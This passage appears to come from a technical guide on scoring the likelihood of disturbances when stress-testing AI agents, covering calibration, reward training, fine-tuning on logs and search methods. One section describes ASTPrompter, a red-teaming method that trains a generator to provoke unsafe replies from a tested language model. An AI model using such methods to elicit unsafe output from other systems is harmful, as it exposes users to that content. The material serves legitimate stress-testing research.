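Commercial interfaces give limited access to token probabilities. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, the interface can return the log-probability of each generated token and of up to 20 likely alternatives at each position. That is enough for a field with a few one-letter codes, as long as the rare codes are among the 20, but the interface does not return log-probabilities for the tokens of an existing text. The description of the log-probability parameter does not specify whether the values are calculated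 before or after temperature is applied. A tester can find out by requesting the same one-token answer at two temperatures and comparing the values.

For models that reason before they answer, even this is usually unavailable. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings unless they switch reasoning off. They can do that with GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to models from many companies, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as rejecting any temperature or top-p other than the default. Anthropic's guide to that model says programmers also cannot supply the beginning of its answer, so they cannot ask it to continue a partly written scenario in its own turn.

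Reasoning also makes the probability of a seller's message harder to compute, because that probability is an average over everything the selling agent might have written in its reasoning first. The probability computed after one chain of reasoning can be much higher or lower than that average. If sellers use reasoning models, the tester can still run the agent many times in the same state and count how often coarse outcomes occur, such as setting a deadline. A model with downloadable weights is more practical for scoring written events.

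### Entropy calibration

Temperature and truncation are popular because text drawn from a base model at T = 1 tends to deteriorate as it gets longer. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measure this by comparing two averages. If p is the model and p* the distribution of human text,

$$H=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\,[-\log p(w)],\qquad L=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p^*}\,[-\log p(w)].$$

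The entropy H is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to its own texts. The log loss L is the same average for texts that people wrote. A model is entropy-calibrated if H and L are equal. When H is higher than L, the model's texts are more erratic than human ones and tend towards incoherence, and when H is lower, they tend towards repetition.

Cao and colleagues tested four families of base models, Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia, with roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia passages, stories, and solutions to programming problems from their first 128 tokens. The experiments used 5,000 examples per setting and limited the continuations to 1,024 tokens. The log loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end, while the entropy per token on the models' own text kept rising, so the gap between the two widened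 with length.

They attribute this to accumulated error. During training, a model predicts the next token of human-written text, but during generation it continues its own text, including any odd tokens it has sampled. Each odd token makes another more likely.

Larger models had only slightly less calibration error on prose. Cao and colleagues fitted the error as a power of model size and found average exponents near −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. At those rates, a model 100 times as large has about a fifth less error on prose and three-quarters less on code. The newer model families had exponents of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code, while the older ones showed almost no improvement on prose with size. All of these models are at least two years old, so current ones may drift less.

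A simplified model offers an explanation. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, and that a language model becomes incoherent whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. The chance of this falls with the amount of training data m as m^(1/α − 1). In the two prose collections, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely helps. Natural language has so many rare words that a larger collection always brings new ones. In code, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −1/3. Cao and colleagues caution that three data sets are too few to establish the link firmly.

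Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8. Each reduction lowered the entropy but raised the log loss, which means that the model gave lower probabilities to what people write. Instruction tuning had the same two effects, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. Joint cooling could in principle correct the entropy without raising the log loss, but nobody can compute it for long texts. Cao and colleagues prove that another method, which lowers the probability of tokens that lead to unpredictable continuations, could do this in a reasonable number of steps. They call it impractical too, because it would need a separately trained predictor for every position and every candidate token.

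In a stress test, long generated scenarios can therefore score lower than real ones for reasons unrelated to their events. If the gap between entropy and log loss grew steadily from 0 to 0.4 nats per token over 500 tokens, a generated scenario would score 100 nats lower, on average, than a real incident report of the same length. A search that mixes the two would nearly always prefer the real reports.

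The previous section described the opposite trend, in which generated tokens become more predictable later in a response. The two findings probably come from different models and settings, since instruction tuning and low temperatures both reduce entropy. A tester should check which trend the scoring model follows by plotting the average log-probability at each position for generated scenarios and for real records.

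Drift also affects which failures a search finds. If a customer persona's tenth message no longer makes sense in the conversation, an agent that overspends in response has failed on a disturbance that real customers rarely produce. Ten messages of 100 tokens are together as long as the longest continuations in the study. Lowering the temperature makes the messages more coherent, but it also removes rare behaviour, which often causes failures. It is safer to keep generated texts short, for instance by having the model write only a brief notice from a structured record. If a longer text needs a lower temperature to stay readable, the tester can generate it at that temperature and still score it with unmodified probabilities.

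### A rule for each use

**When the model is the source of the disturbances**, the tester should score messages with the temperature and truncation settings used in deployment. If the sellers' agents run at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95, the true probability of a message reflects both settings at each token. A message that truncation excludes has a probability of zero in this case, because no seller's agent can send it. If sellers use different settings, the tester should treat each combination as a separate kind of seller with its own market share.

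**When the model stands in for people or events**, the deployed settings have no special meaning, and the tester can fit one temperature to held-out real data, meaning records that played no other part in building the test. For a structured field, let s_i be the state in round i and y_i the option that really occurred. The fitted temperature is

$$\hat T=\arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_T(y_i\mid s_i).$$

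Mattei and Loureiro show that this loss is convex in 1/T, so a simple numerical search finds the minimum. At the minimum, the average loss that the model's probabilities predict equals the average loss on the real outcomes. Overfitting is also unlikely because only one number is fitted, except when the model's most probable option occurred every time in the record, as in a month with no incidents. The fit then drives the temperature towards zero and makes every disturbance impossible. To prevent this, they suggest keeping the fitted temperature at or above 1.

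The tester should fit the temperature using the log loss on real records, not the entropy of generated text, because the two can favor different temperatures. Cao and colleagues' base models needed a temperature below 1 to match their entropy to their log loss, but cooling made the log loss worse. For a record with several fields, the tester can also cool the joint distribution exactly. The marketplace record has at most 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 combinations, so the normalizing sum is easy to compute.

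Fitting a single temperature corrects probabilities that are too extreme or too even throughout. Model B's failure probabilities were the squares of the true ones. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots, and after rescaling, both failure probabilities are within about 1% of the true values. Post-training often harms calibration, so a post-trained scorer is likely to need a larger correction than a base model.

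A single temperature cannot correct Model A, whose failure probabilities were all ten times too small. A temperature of 1.5 raises the payment failure from 1 in 1,000 to the correct 1 in 100, but it also raises the revised order from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 470, roughly twice its true probability of 1 in 1,000. Temperature also cannot correct reporting bias, which ranks events in the wrong order of probability, because it preserves the ranking. Because the temperature is fitted only to the average loss, it may leave probabilities too high in calm states and too low during an outage.

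Correcting these errors takes more parameters, such as a separate offset for each event's log-probability. An offset of about 2.3 nats for both failures would correct Model A. But estimating each offset requires enough real cases of its event, and 1,000 recorded rounds are expected to contain about 50 late replies, 10 payment failures and one revised order. Even a single shared temperature will therefore be fitted mostly to the common events, and applying it to revised orders is an extrapolation.

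## Choosing between base, fine-tuned and post-trained models

Reward training, a large part of post-training, shifts each text's log-probability by an amount that depends on how highly a judge rates the text. Fitting a temperature cannot undo this shift, because it divides every log-probability by the same number. The log-probability a post-trained model assigns to a scenario therefore depends on both how plausible the scenario is and how good an answer it would make.

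### What reward training does to a probability

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its texts earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If p is the starting model, r(x) the reward for text x and q the distribution that training adjusts, the objective is

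$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighted by β. In practice, p has often already been fine-tuned on example answers, but the derivation is simplest if p is the base model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the distribution that maximises this objective:

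$$q^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, has a short proof. Writing out the divergence between any q and q* gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)=\log Z+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(x)]=\log Z-\tfrac{1}{\beta}J(q),$$

so J(q) = β[log Z − KL(q ‖ q*)]. Z does not depend on q, and a divergence is never negative, so J is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when q equals q*.

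For a stress test, the odds between two texts matter most. Z cancels in the ratio, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out:

$$\log\frac{q^*(x_1)}{q^*(x_2)}=\log\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}+\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}.$$

With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 shifts the log-odds by 5 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 148. In the marketplace, a late reply is 50 times as likely as a revised paid order. If the base model matches this ratio and the reward model scores the story of the revised order 0.5 higher, perhaps because it is more interesting to read, the post-trained model makes the revised order three times as likely as the late reply. Changing the temperature cannot make the late reply the more likely event again, because temperature preserves the ranking. With this reward gap, the ranking flips when β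 is below 0.5 divided by log 50, or about 0.13. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common, and at that value a reward gap of 0.1 shifts the log-odds by 100 nats.

Two texts with the same reward keep the relative odds the base model gave them, whatever the value of β. If the reward is 1 for an acceptable text and 0 for any other, q* approaches the base model's distribution restricted to acceptable texts, P(x | approved), as β approaches zero. A prompt that asks for failures similarly changes the distribution from P(x | s) to P(x | F, s).

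Nobody publishes the reward for a sentence about a payment outage, so a tester can't calculate the shift in advance. The direction of the shift is easier to guess for customer messages. If raters prefer courteous text, post-training makes a polite complaint more probable relative to a curt one, which may partly explain why the simulated customers described earlier gave such uniformly positive feedback. Subtracting r(x)/β from the score would remove the shift, but a tester without the reward model can only work out that term by comparing the post-trained model with the base model. A tester who has the base model can skip this correction and use that model for scoring.

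### How real training departs from the formula

Some training recipes omit the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal model then puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, or texts if several tie. Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models recommends dropping the penalty as too conservative. These models typically get a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model that always writes the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the base model's full variety of correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to the expected-reward objective, whose pressure the penalty counteracts but does not remove.

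Even with the penalty, a real network may be unable to represent q* exactly, and the best available approximation can distort the relative probabilities of correct outputs. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, of which the first three are correct. The base model gives those three probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, so for small β the ideal probabilities are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One imperfect candidate nearly keeps these proportions and is correct 93% of the time. Another gives 0.88 to the third output and 0.05 to each of the other two correct ones, and is correct 98% of the time. For β below about 0.06, the second candidate scores better on the objective, even though it makes the third output about 18 times as likely as the second. Those two outputs have the same reward, and the base model gives the second a higher probability. A tester therefore can't assume that fine-tuning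 will preserve the base model's relative probabilities for outputs with equal rewards.

The penalty is also hard to implement. Training software cannot sum over all possible texts, so it estimates the divergence from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined four ways of using this estimate in training and found that only one pushes the model in the right direction on average. GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, popularised one of the other three. Another has an average effect of zero, so it amounts to no penalty, however large β is. GX-Chen and colleagues add that GRPO may in effect penalise the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(p ‖ q). If so, the optimum is βp(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and a given reward gap no longer shifts the odds by a fixed number of nats.

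Increasing β doesn't fully solve the problem either. The usual penalty is an average over texts the trained model writes, so texts the model has stopped writing barely affect the penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that a larger β sharply reduced this penalty, but KL(p ‖ q), which does account for the missing texts, fell much more slowly. A stress test needs those texts because many failures start with something unusual.

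If both the base and post-trained versions of a model are available, a tester can calculate log q(x) − log p(x) for every candidate scenario. If the difference is nearly the same across scenarios, post-training has barely affected their ranking. The post-trained model is most likely to misrank scenarios with unusually large or small differences.

### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

Most evidence on how post-training affects probabilities comes from exam questions. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group a model's answers by the probability the model gave them, find the gap in each group between that probability and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps. If a model assigns 80% probability to every answer and gets 60% of them right, the error is 20 percentage points.

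OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pre-trained model's probabilities for the letters A to D closely matched how often each was correct, but the post-trained model's matched much less well. The two versions were about equally accurate on the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams, so the poorer match did not show in exam results.

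Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, studied four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Developers had trained one, Vicuna, with human feedback and the other three with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Xiao and colleagues attribute the models' overconfidence to preference collapse. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, a calibrated model should favour it by 60 to 40, but training may push the ratio to 95 to 5. The model then also strongly favours one option on exam questions, whether or not that option is correct.

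They tried two repairs, a single temperature and further training on the correct answer letters, each fitted on 3,000 questions from three exam collections. They tested both on 2,000 other questions from the same collections and 2,000 from a different one, ARC-Challenge. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points.

| Model | Same collections: original / temperature / further training | Different collection: original / temperature / further training |
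|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 19.5 / 11.3 / 2.4 | 12.1 / 6.8 / 6.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 / 6.0 / 3.8 | 8.5 / 2.2 / 3.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 / 6.7 / 5.4 | 13.3 / 11.6 / 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 / 8.0 / 6.5 | 13.2 / 9.9 / 4.2 |

Further training gave the lower error in six of the eight comparisons and did not reduce accuracy. But these figures cover only the option with the highest probability, which is seldom the disturbance that causes a failure. Xiao and colleagues also report a class-wise error, which averages the gaps over all four options. By this measure, the single temperature did better than further training for all four models on the same collections, while further training did better for three of them on the different collection. The results do not clearly favour either repair for a tester who needs the probabilities of unlikely options.

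Neither measure is sensitive to rare events, because both use differences between probabilities instead of ratios. The faulty Model A gave two failures a tenth of their correct probability. If those are the only possible failures, it gives a round without failure a probability of 99.9% instead of the correct 98.9%. Its calibration error is then one percentage point, lower than any in the table, but it is useless for estimating risk.

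A model can have a low calibration error and still predict poorly. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model only to reduce calibration error, it drifted towards random guessing, with a calibration error near zero and an accuracy of 25%. Similarly, a model of a marketplace that always gives payment failure its long-run rate of 1% is calibrated, but it doesn't assign a higher probability of failure when card payments are already slow.

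Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has a related effect. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Without countermeasures, the model's entropy collapsed, meaning it concentrated its probability on few tokens. Before training, the model generally gave correct solutions a higher average log-probability per token than incorrect ones. Training raised this average for both and narrowed the gap between them, making it a worse guide to which solutions were correct.

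Entropy also fell on the text of the prompts, most for mathematics but also for other subjects, so a tester who uses such a model only to score existing text can also expect its probabilities to be too concentrated. Jin and colleagues identify three influences on the collapse: the limits on how far one update can change a token's probability, the number of updates per batch of generated answers, and the diversity of the training problems. They avoided the collapse by adding a term that held entropy near its original level. With this term, accuracy kept improving and ended higher on a competition test than without it.

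Post-trained models can thus differ widely in calibration, and their developers rarely publish measurements of it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and OLMo 3. Xiao and colleagues mention in passing that Meta's post-trained Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably calibrated in their tests, so a tester can't assume that every post-trained model is poorly calibrated.

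Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also cite evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer attributed to them than in the same answer attributed to the user. Moving a scenario from the user's turn to the assistant's could therefore change its score, so a tester who must use a post-trained model should put all scenarios in the user's turn or all in the assistant's.

### Calibration over whole answers

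A scenario is many tokens long, and a model that is well calibrated on one-letter answers may not be well calibrated on whole texts. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested longer answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). For each question they drew 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and checked how often that group was right. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

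Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated when the prompt asked for a short answer or a full sentence, and size made little difference. The post-trained models were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO, which was badly miscalibrated.

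Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation depends on the training objective. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the model's log loss. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can reduce its log loss. They then assume that training on log loss already makes the adjustments that are easy to learn. Base training and fine-tuning on examples both minimise log loss, but reward training does not, so nothing in it preserves calibration.

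This is the best available argument for using a base model as the scorer, and it agrees with the small advantage of base models on Kauf and colleagues' sentence pairs. But Nakkiran and colleagues' questions each have one correct answer, and their measure covers only the most common answer, whereas a stress test needs the frequencies of many possible events. The argument also applies only to text like the training text, so it does not reduce the reporting bias described earlier. A base model may predict accurately how often outages appear in published logs and still be wrong about how often they occur in a particular payment service.

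Improving a model's calibration on multiple-choice questions probably does little to calibrate the probabilities it assigns to whole scenarios. The further training Xiao and colleagues test adjusts the probability of a single answer letter, and they leave longer answers to future work. A temperature fitted to answer letters has unpredictable effects on a long text, because lowering the temperature for each token separately can change which of two texts is more probable. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses a separate error measure for open-ended answers because the multiple-choice measures require a fixed list of options. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that researchers have not yet agreed on what confidence and correctness mean for open-ended answers.

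The repairs are more useful for structured fields, where the model also chooses between letters. A tester who can only use a post-trained model should therefore score disturbances as fields and fit the correction to real marketplace records. A correction fitted to exam questions may not transfer to those records. Even when the change was only from one exam collection to another, OLMo 2 still had an error of 11.6 points after temperature scaling.

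### Fine-tuning on logs and messages

A company with its own incident logs or customer messages can continue training a base model on them, using the same next-token objective. With enough data, the model's probabilities shift from how often people write something on the web towards how often it appears in the company's records. The frequencies in those records are usually much closer to what the tester needs.

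The model also picks up the gaps in its source data. A log contains only what the monitoring software detects, so it may have no entry for a seller who replies slightly late. It may record one outage a hundred times, once for each affected customer. Chat transcripts leave out customers who phoned or gave up. Data collected before a change of payment provider describe the old provider's faults.

Training only on incident reports creates a larger error. Of the roughly 61 disturbances expected in 1,000 marketplace rounds, 10 are payment failures. A model trained only on reports of these 61 disturbances would learn a rate of 16% for payment failures, when they occur in 1% of rounds. The tester must either include uneventful rounds in the training data in their true proportion or multiply the model's probabilities by the overall incident rate.

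A small data set also makes memorisation more likely. After many passes through a few hundred reports, a model can reproduce them nearly word for word. It then assigns very high probabilities to these reports and too little probability to outages that differ from them. A search for likely failures would rank old incidents first simply because they were in the training data.

The log loss on held-out records can show whether a model is learning general patterns or memorising its training data. The tester calculates it before fine-tuning and after each pass through the data. Suppose the loss falls from 60 nats per entry to 35 after one pass and then climbs to 48 after five, while the loss on the training entries keeps falling to 5. The first pass improved the model, but in later passes it mostly memorised the training entries, so the tester should keep the model from the first pass. The tester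 should split the records by date and keep all entries about one incident on the same side. Otherwise, near-copies of training entries will appear in the held-out set, and memorisation will lower the held-out loss too.

A lower loss on whole entries can still mislead, because most of the loss comes from wording. A model that learns the company's abbreviations may lower its loss by 20 nats per entry without learning anything about how often payments fail. The tester should therefore also calculate the loss on the event alone, such as the first field of the marketplace record. Even perfect probabilities for that field give an average loss of about 0.3 nats, so small differences matter. If a model gives payment failures a tenth of their true probability and moves the difference to "nothing unusual", its loss rises by about 0.014 nats per round, or 14 nats over 1,000 rounds, which is easy to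 detect. The same mistake with revised orders, which are rarer, adds only about 1.4 nats over 1,000 rounds, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. Held-out loss therefore can't validate the probabilities of the rarest events without a very large number of records.

The tester should start from a base model, since log-loss training doesn't aim to remove the shift that reward training has already added. Fine-tuning on examples can harm calibration, though the Mistral comparison suggests it doesn't have to. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) identifies a model's prior knowledge of the training material as a possible cause. In one of Xiao and colleagues' variants, Llama 3.1 learned to predict the text of the questions as well as the answer letters. Its accuracy on the same collections rose from 62% to 83%, but its calibration error was 9.0 points, compared with 2.4 after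 training on the letters alone. The tester should compare the fine-tuned model with both the original model and a plain table of event frequencies, because the table may predict the event field just as well.

### Hidden reasoning

If z is a chain of reasoning and x the visible text that follows it, the average over chains mentioned in the previous section is

$$P(x\mid s)=\sum_z P(z\mid s)\,P(x\mid s,z).$$

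The log-probabilities of the visible tokens give only P(x | s, z) for the one chain that the model wrote. Suppose a seller's agent decides to press the buyer in 10% of its chains, and after those chains it sends "We can hold this price for ten minutes" with probability 0.02. After the other 90%, it sends that message with probability 0.000001. The message's true probability is about 0.002, but a score based on one chain is either ten times too high or 2,000 times too low.

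The tester can estimate the sum by drawing many chains without showing the model the message, calculating the message's probability after each one, and averaging those probabilities. Averaging the log-probabilities instead gives the wrong answer, which in this example is −12.8 nats, whereas the logarithm of the true probability is −6.2. About 900 chains are enough for a relative standard error of 10%. Counting how often the agent sends the exact message would take about 50,000 runs for the same precision, but it works even when the interface hides the chains. If only 1 chain in 10,000 leads to the message, a sample of 900 will usually contain no such chain, and the estimate will be far too low.

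When the seller's agent is a reasoning model, this sum is the correct probability of its message, even if the model is poorly calibrated on exam questions. In that case, reward training is part of the process that generates the disturbance, so scoring the message with a base model would give the wrong probability.

For customers and events, reasoning adds another source of error. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, even base models lost their calibration on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step. Their most common answer to school problems was nearly always right, but it made up too small a share of the samples to match that accuracy. The explanation above holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer. On a hard problem, it can't do that until it has finished reasoning. The simplest scorer for an event is therefore a base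 model that reads the operations log and assigns a probability to the next entry without reasoning first.

### Available models

The commercial interfaces described in the previous section are a poor fit for this work. They restrict access to log-probabilities, and the GPT-6 models discussed there are all post-trained.

Returned values can also be too coarse. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini's probability for its answer was exactly 1 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o's was exactly 1 on 22.7%. A correction fitted to real outcomes brought GPT-4o's calibration error to 4.8 points or less on every test, but a correction based only on the returned probability cannot distinguish between answers returned as 1, even if some were much less certain than others. In a stress test, a probability of exactly 1 for "nothing unusual" gives every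 disturbance a probability of zero. Before relying on an interface, a tester should count how often it returns such values for the marketplace fields.

Models with downloadable weights avoid these restrictions, and several families include both a base and a post-trained version. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) lists the first three pairs in this table, and Nakkiran and colleagues used the Mistral versions.

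| Family and size | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | gemma-3-27b-pt | gemma-3-27b-it |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | zephyr-7b-sft-full (examples only), zephyr-7b-dpo-full (examples and DPO) |

These base models are much less capable than the best current models, and a stronger post-trained model will often write better scenarios. The post-trained model can therefore generate the scenarios while a base model scores them. An older base model's training data may not cover a payment service launched last year, but the scoring context can include a description of the service and its recent record.

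## Searching for the most likely failure

Once a scorer is in place, the tester needs an algorithm that proposes disturbances and improves on them. The tree search that Lee and colleagues used for aircraft also works for text if each random seed makes the language model write one message. The number of possible messages is practically unlimited, so the search has to limit how many it tries in each state. After N visits to a state, it may hold about kN^α different seeds there. If k is 1 and α is 0.5, 100 visits allow ten messages, and the search uses the other visits to learn where those ten lead. It chooses among them by the largest value of

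$$Q+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}},$$

where Q is the average total reward of the runs that used the message, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets how strongly the search favours messages it has rarely tried.

The alternative is to train a second language model to write the disturbances. *ASTPrompter*, by Hardy, Liu and colleagues at Stanford University, does this for failures in which a language model produces unsafe text.

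### How ASTPrompter works

The system under test is a base model, Llama 3.1 8B in the main experiment, and the generator is a separate copy of it. The two continue a conversation that began on Reddit, alternating for three turns each. Hardy and colleagues used a public collection of 3,103 conversations. They discarded openings that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, rated as probably unsafe, so that any failure would come from the generator's text rather than the opening.

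Let s be the conversation so far, a the generator's text of n tokens, and s′ the tested model's reply. The reward is

$$R=\alpha\,U(s')+\zeta\,U(a,s')+\gamma\,\frac{\log p_{\text{tested}}(a\mid s)}{n}.$$

U is Llama Guard's estimate of the probability that the text is unsafe, first for the reply alone and then for the generator's text and the reply together. The weights α, ζ and γ balance the three terms.

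At each turn, the generator writes two candidate texts, the tested model replies to both, and the reward decides which candidate wins. Training then makes the winner a⁺ more probable relative to the loser a⁻. The method is called identity preference optimisation. If π is the generator and π₀ the model it started from, the loss is

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)\,\pi_0(a^-\mid s)}{\pi(a^-\mid s)\,\pi_0(a^+\mid s)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right]^2 .$$

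The experiments set β to 0.01, which makes the target log-ratio 50 nats whether the winner's reward was higher by 0.5 or by 0.001. The rewards therefore affect training only by determining the winner. Each reward also covers only one turn, so a harmless remark that sets up a failure two turns later gets no reward for that failure.

The table compares the trained generator with four other sources of text. AdvPrompter is an earlier method that trains a generator on its own successful outputs. Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token, computed here from the tested model's probabilities.

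| Source of text | Unsafe replies | Mean log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter, with γ = 0.25 | 39.0% | 3.667 |
| Base model fine-tuned on prompts from a toxicity data set | 7.4% | 3.527 |
| AdvPrompter | 5.7% | 4.415 |
| Prompts written by people to provoke chatbots | 3.0% | 4.275 |
| Untuned base model | 2.6% | 3.067 |

The gap in unsafe replies is large, but every figure comes from a single random seed. Hardy and colleagues also sampled all texts at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.7. The search therefore excluded any text with a token outside the most likely 70% of the probability at each step, and the remaining texts were more predictable than ordinary samples.

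### What "2.1 times more likely" means

According to the paper's abstract, ASTPrompter has a success rate 5.1 times higher, using inputs 2.1 times more likely. The two figures seem to come from different comparisons. A success rate about five times higher fits the comparison with the fine-tuned model, but that model's texts were slightly more likely than ASTPrompter's. The 2.1 matches the likelihood gap between ASTPrompter and AdvPrompter, because 4.415 − 3.667 = 0.748 and exp(0.748) is about 2.1.

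This ratio is per token, so for two texts of 20 tokens it compounds to exp(14.96), or about 3 million. Hardy and colleagues describe the difference from the untuned model as "almost no change", but 0.6 nats per token over 20 tokens makes ASTPrompter's text about 160,000 times less likely than the untuned model's. Both figures are rough because they apply averages over many texts to two texts of equal length.

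Besides dividing by length, which can reward padding as described earlier, this reward differs from the objective of adaptive stress testing in how it combines failure and likelihood. In that objective, a run's likelihood counts only if the run ends in failure. Here, failure and likelihood are two terms in a sum, and the trade-off between them depends on length. Suppose for simplicity that α is 1 and ζ is 0. Changing a reply from safe to unsafe then adds 1 to the reward, which at γ = 0.25 offsets a drop in log-likelihood of 4 nats per token. That is 80 nats for a text of 20 tokens and 400 nats for a text of 100. The search therefore accepts far more improbable failures when the text is long.

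Hardy and colleagues varied γ from 0 to 1 and found, as expected, that lower values gave more failures but less likely text. For every source of text they compared, the more predictable texts also drew unsafe replies more often. A search for likely failures may therefore have more to find than the results of a method that ignores likelihood would suggest.

ASTPrompter uses the tested model to score how likely a passage is. This suits developers who want to know which unsafe passages their model might produce while continuing its own text, but it doesn't measure how likely a person is to write the same words. In the marketplace, this approach would use the buying agent's model to estimate how common a customer's complaint is.

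The scores also vary with the model that assigns them. Texts from the Llama-based generator had a mean log-perplexity of 2.070 when Qwen 7B was the tested model and 3.266 when TinyLlama was, a difference of 24 nats over 20 tokens. Each tested model generated its own replies, so the conversations differed, and the models also split text into different tokens. But the ranking of the generators changed too. Among four generators, the one based on TinyLlama produced the second most likely texts when TinyLlama scored them and, by a narrow margin, the least likely when Mistral 7B did.

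A fixed scorer matters most when a tester compares two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues describe a differential form of the method, which runs two simulators in parallel and searches for the most likely disturbances that make one system fail but not the other. If each version of a buying agent scored the disturbances itself, the likelihoods from the two runs would not be comparable.

### Why the most probable text can be useless

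Tree search and ASTPrompter both draw their texts at random. A stronger search that found the most probable text would often return nothing of interest. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show in *MAP's not dead yet* that this can happen even with a perfectly trained model.

Suppose that N good texts are equally likely, and that in a small fraction ε of the training examples one of ten bad texts has replaced the good one. A perfect model gives each bad text a probability of ε/10 and each good text (1 − ε)/N. A bad text is then the mode, the single most probable text, whenever

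$$\varepsilon>\frac{10}{N+10}.$$

For a short sentence with 20 possible translations, the most likely output is a bad translation only if ε, the fraction of bad examples, is above 1/3. For a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, the threshold is 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion were bad, the most likely abstract would be a bad one by an enormous margin, although sampling from the model would produce a bad one only once in a trillion draws.

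An operations log has the same weakness. Suppose the logging software writes an identical blank entry once in 10,000 rounds, while a payment failure occurs once in 100 rounds and can be described in a million equally likely ways. Each description then has a probability of 1 in 100 million, so the blank entry is 10,000 times as likely as any of them.

Yoshida and colleagues found the exact modes of real models. They could do this because a text's probability can only fall as it gets longer, so a search can abandon any beginning that is already less probable than the best complete text found. For LLaMA-7B, a base model, the mode was an empty reply for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The rate was lower for two fine-tuned versions, Alpaca (16%) and Guanaco (7.7%), probably because their training examples always contained full replies. The higher rate of empty modes is a drawback of using base models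 as scorers, which the previous section recommended.

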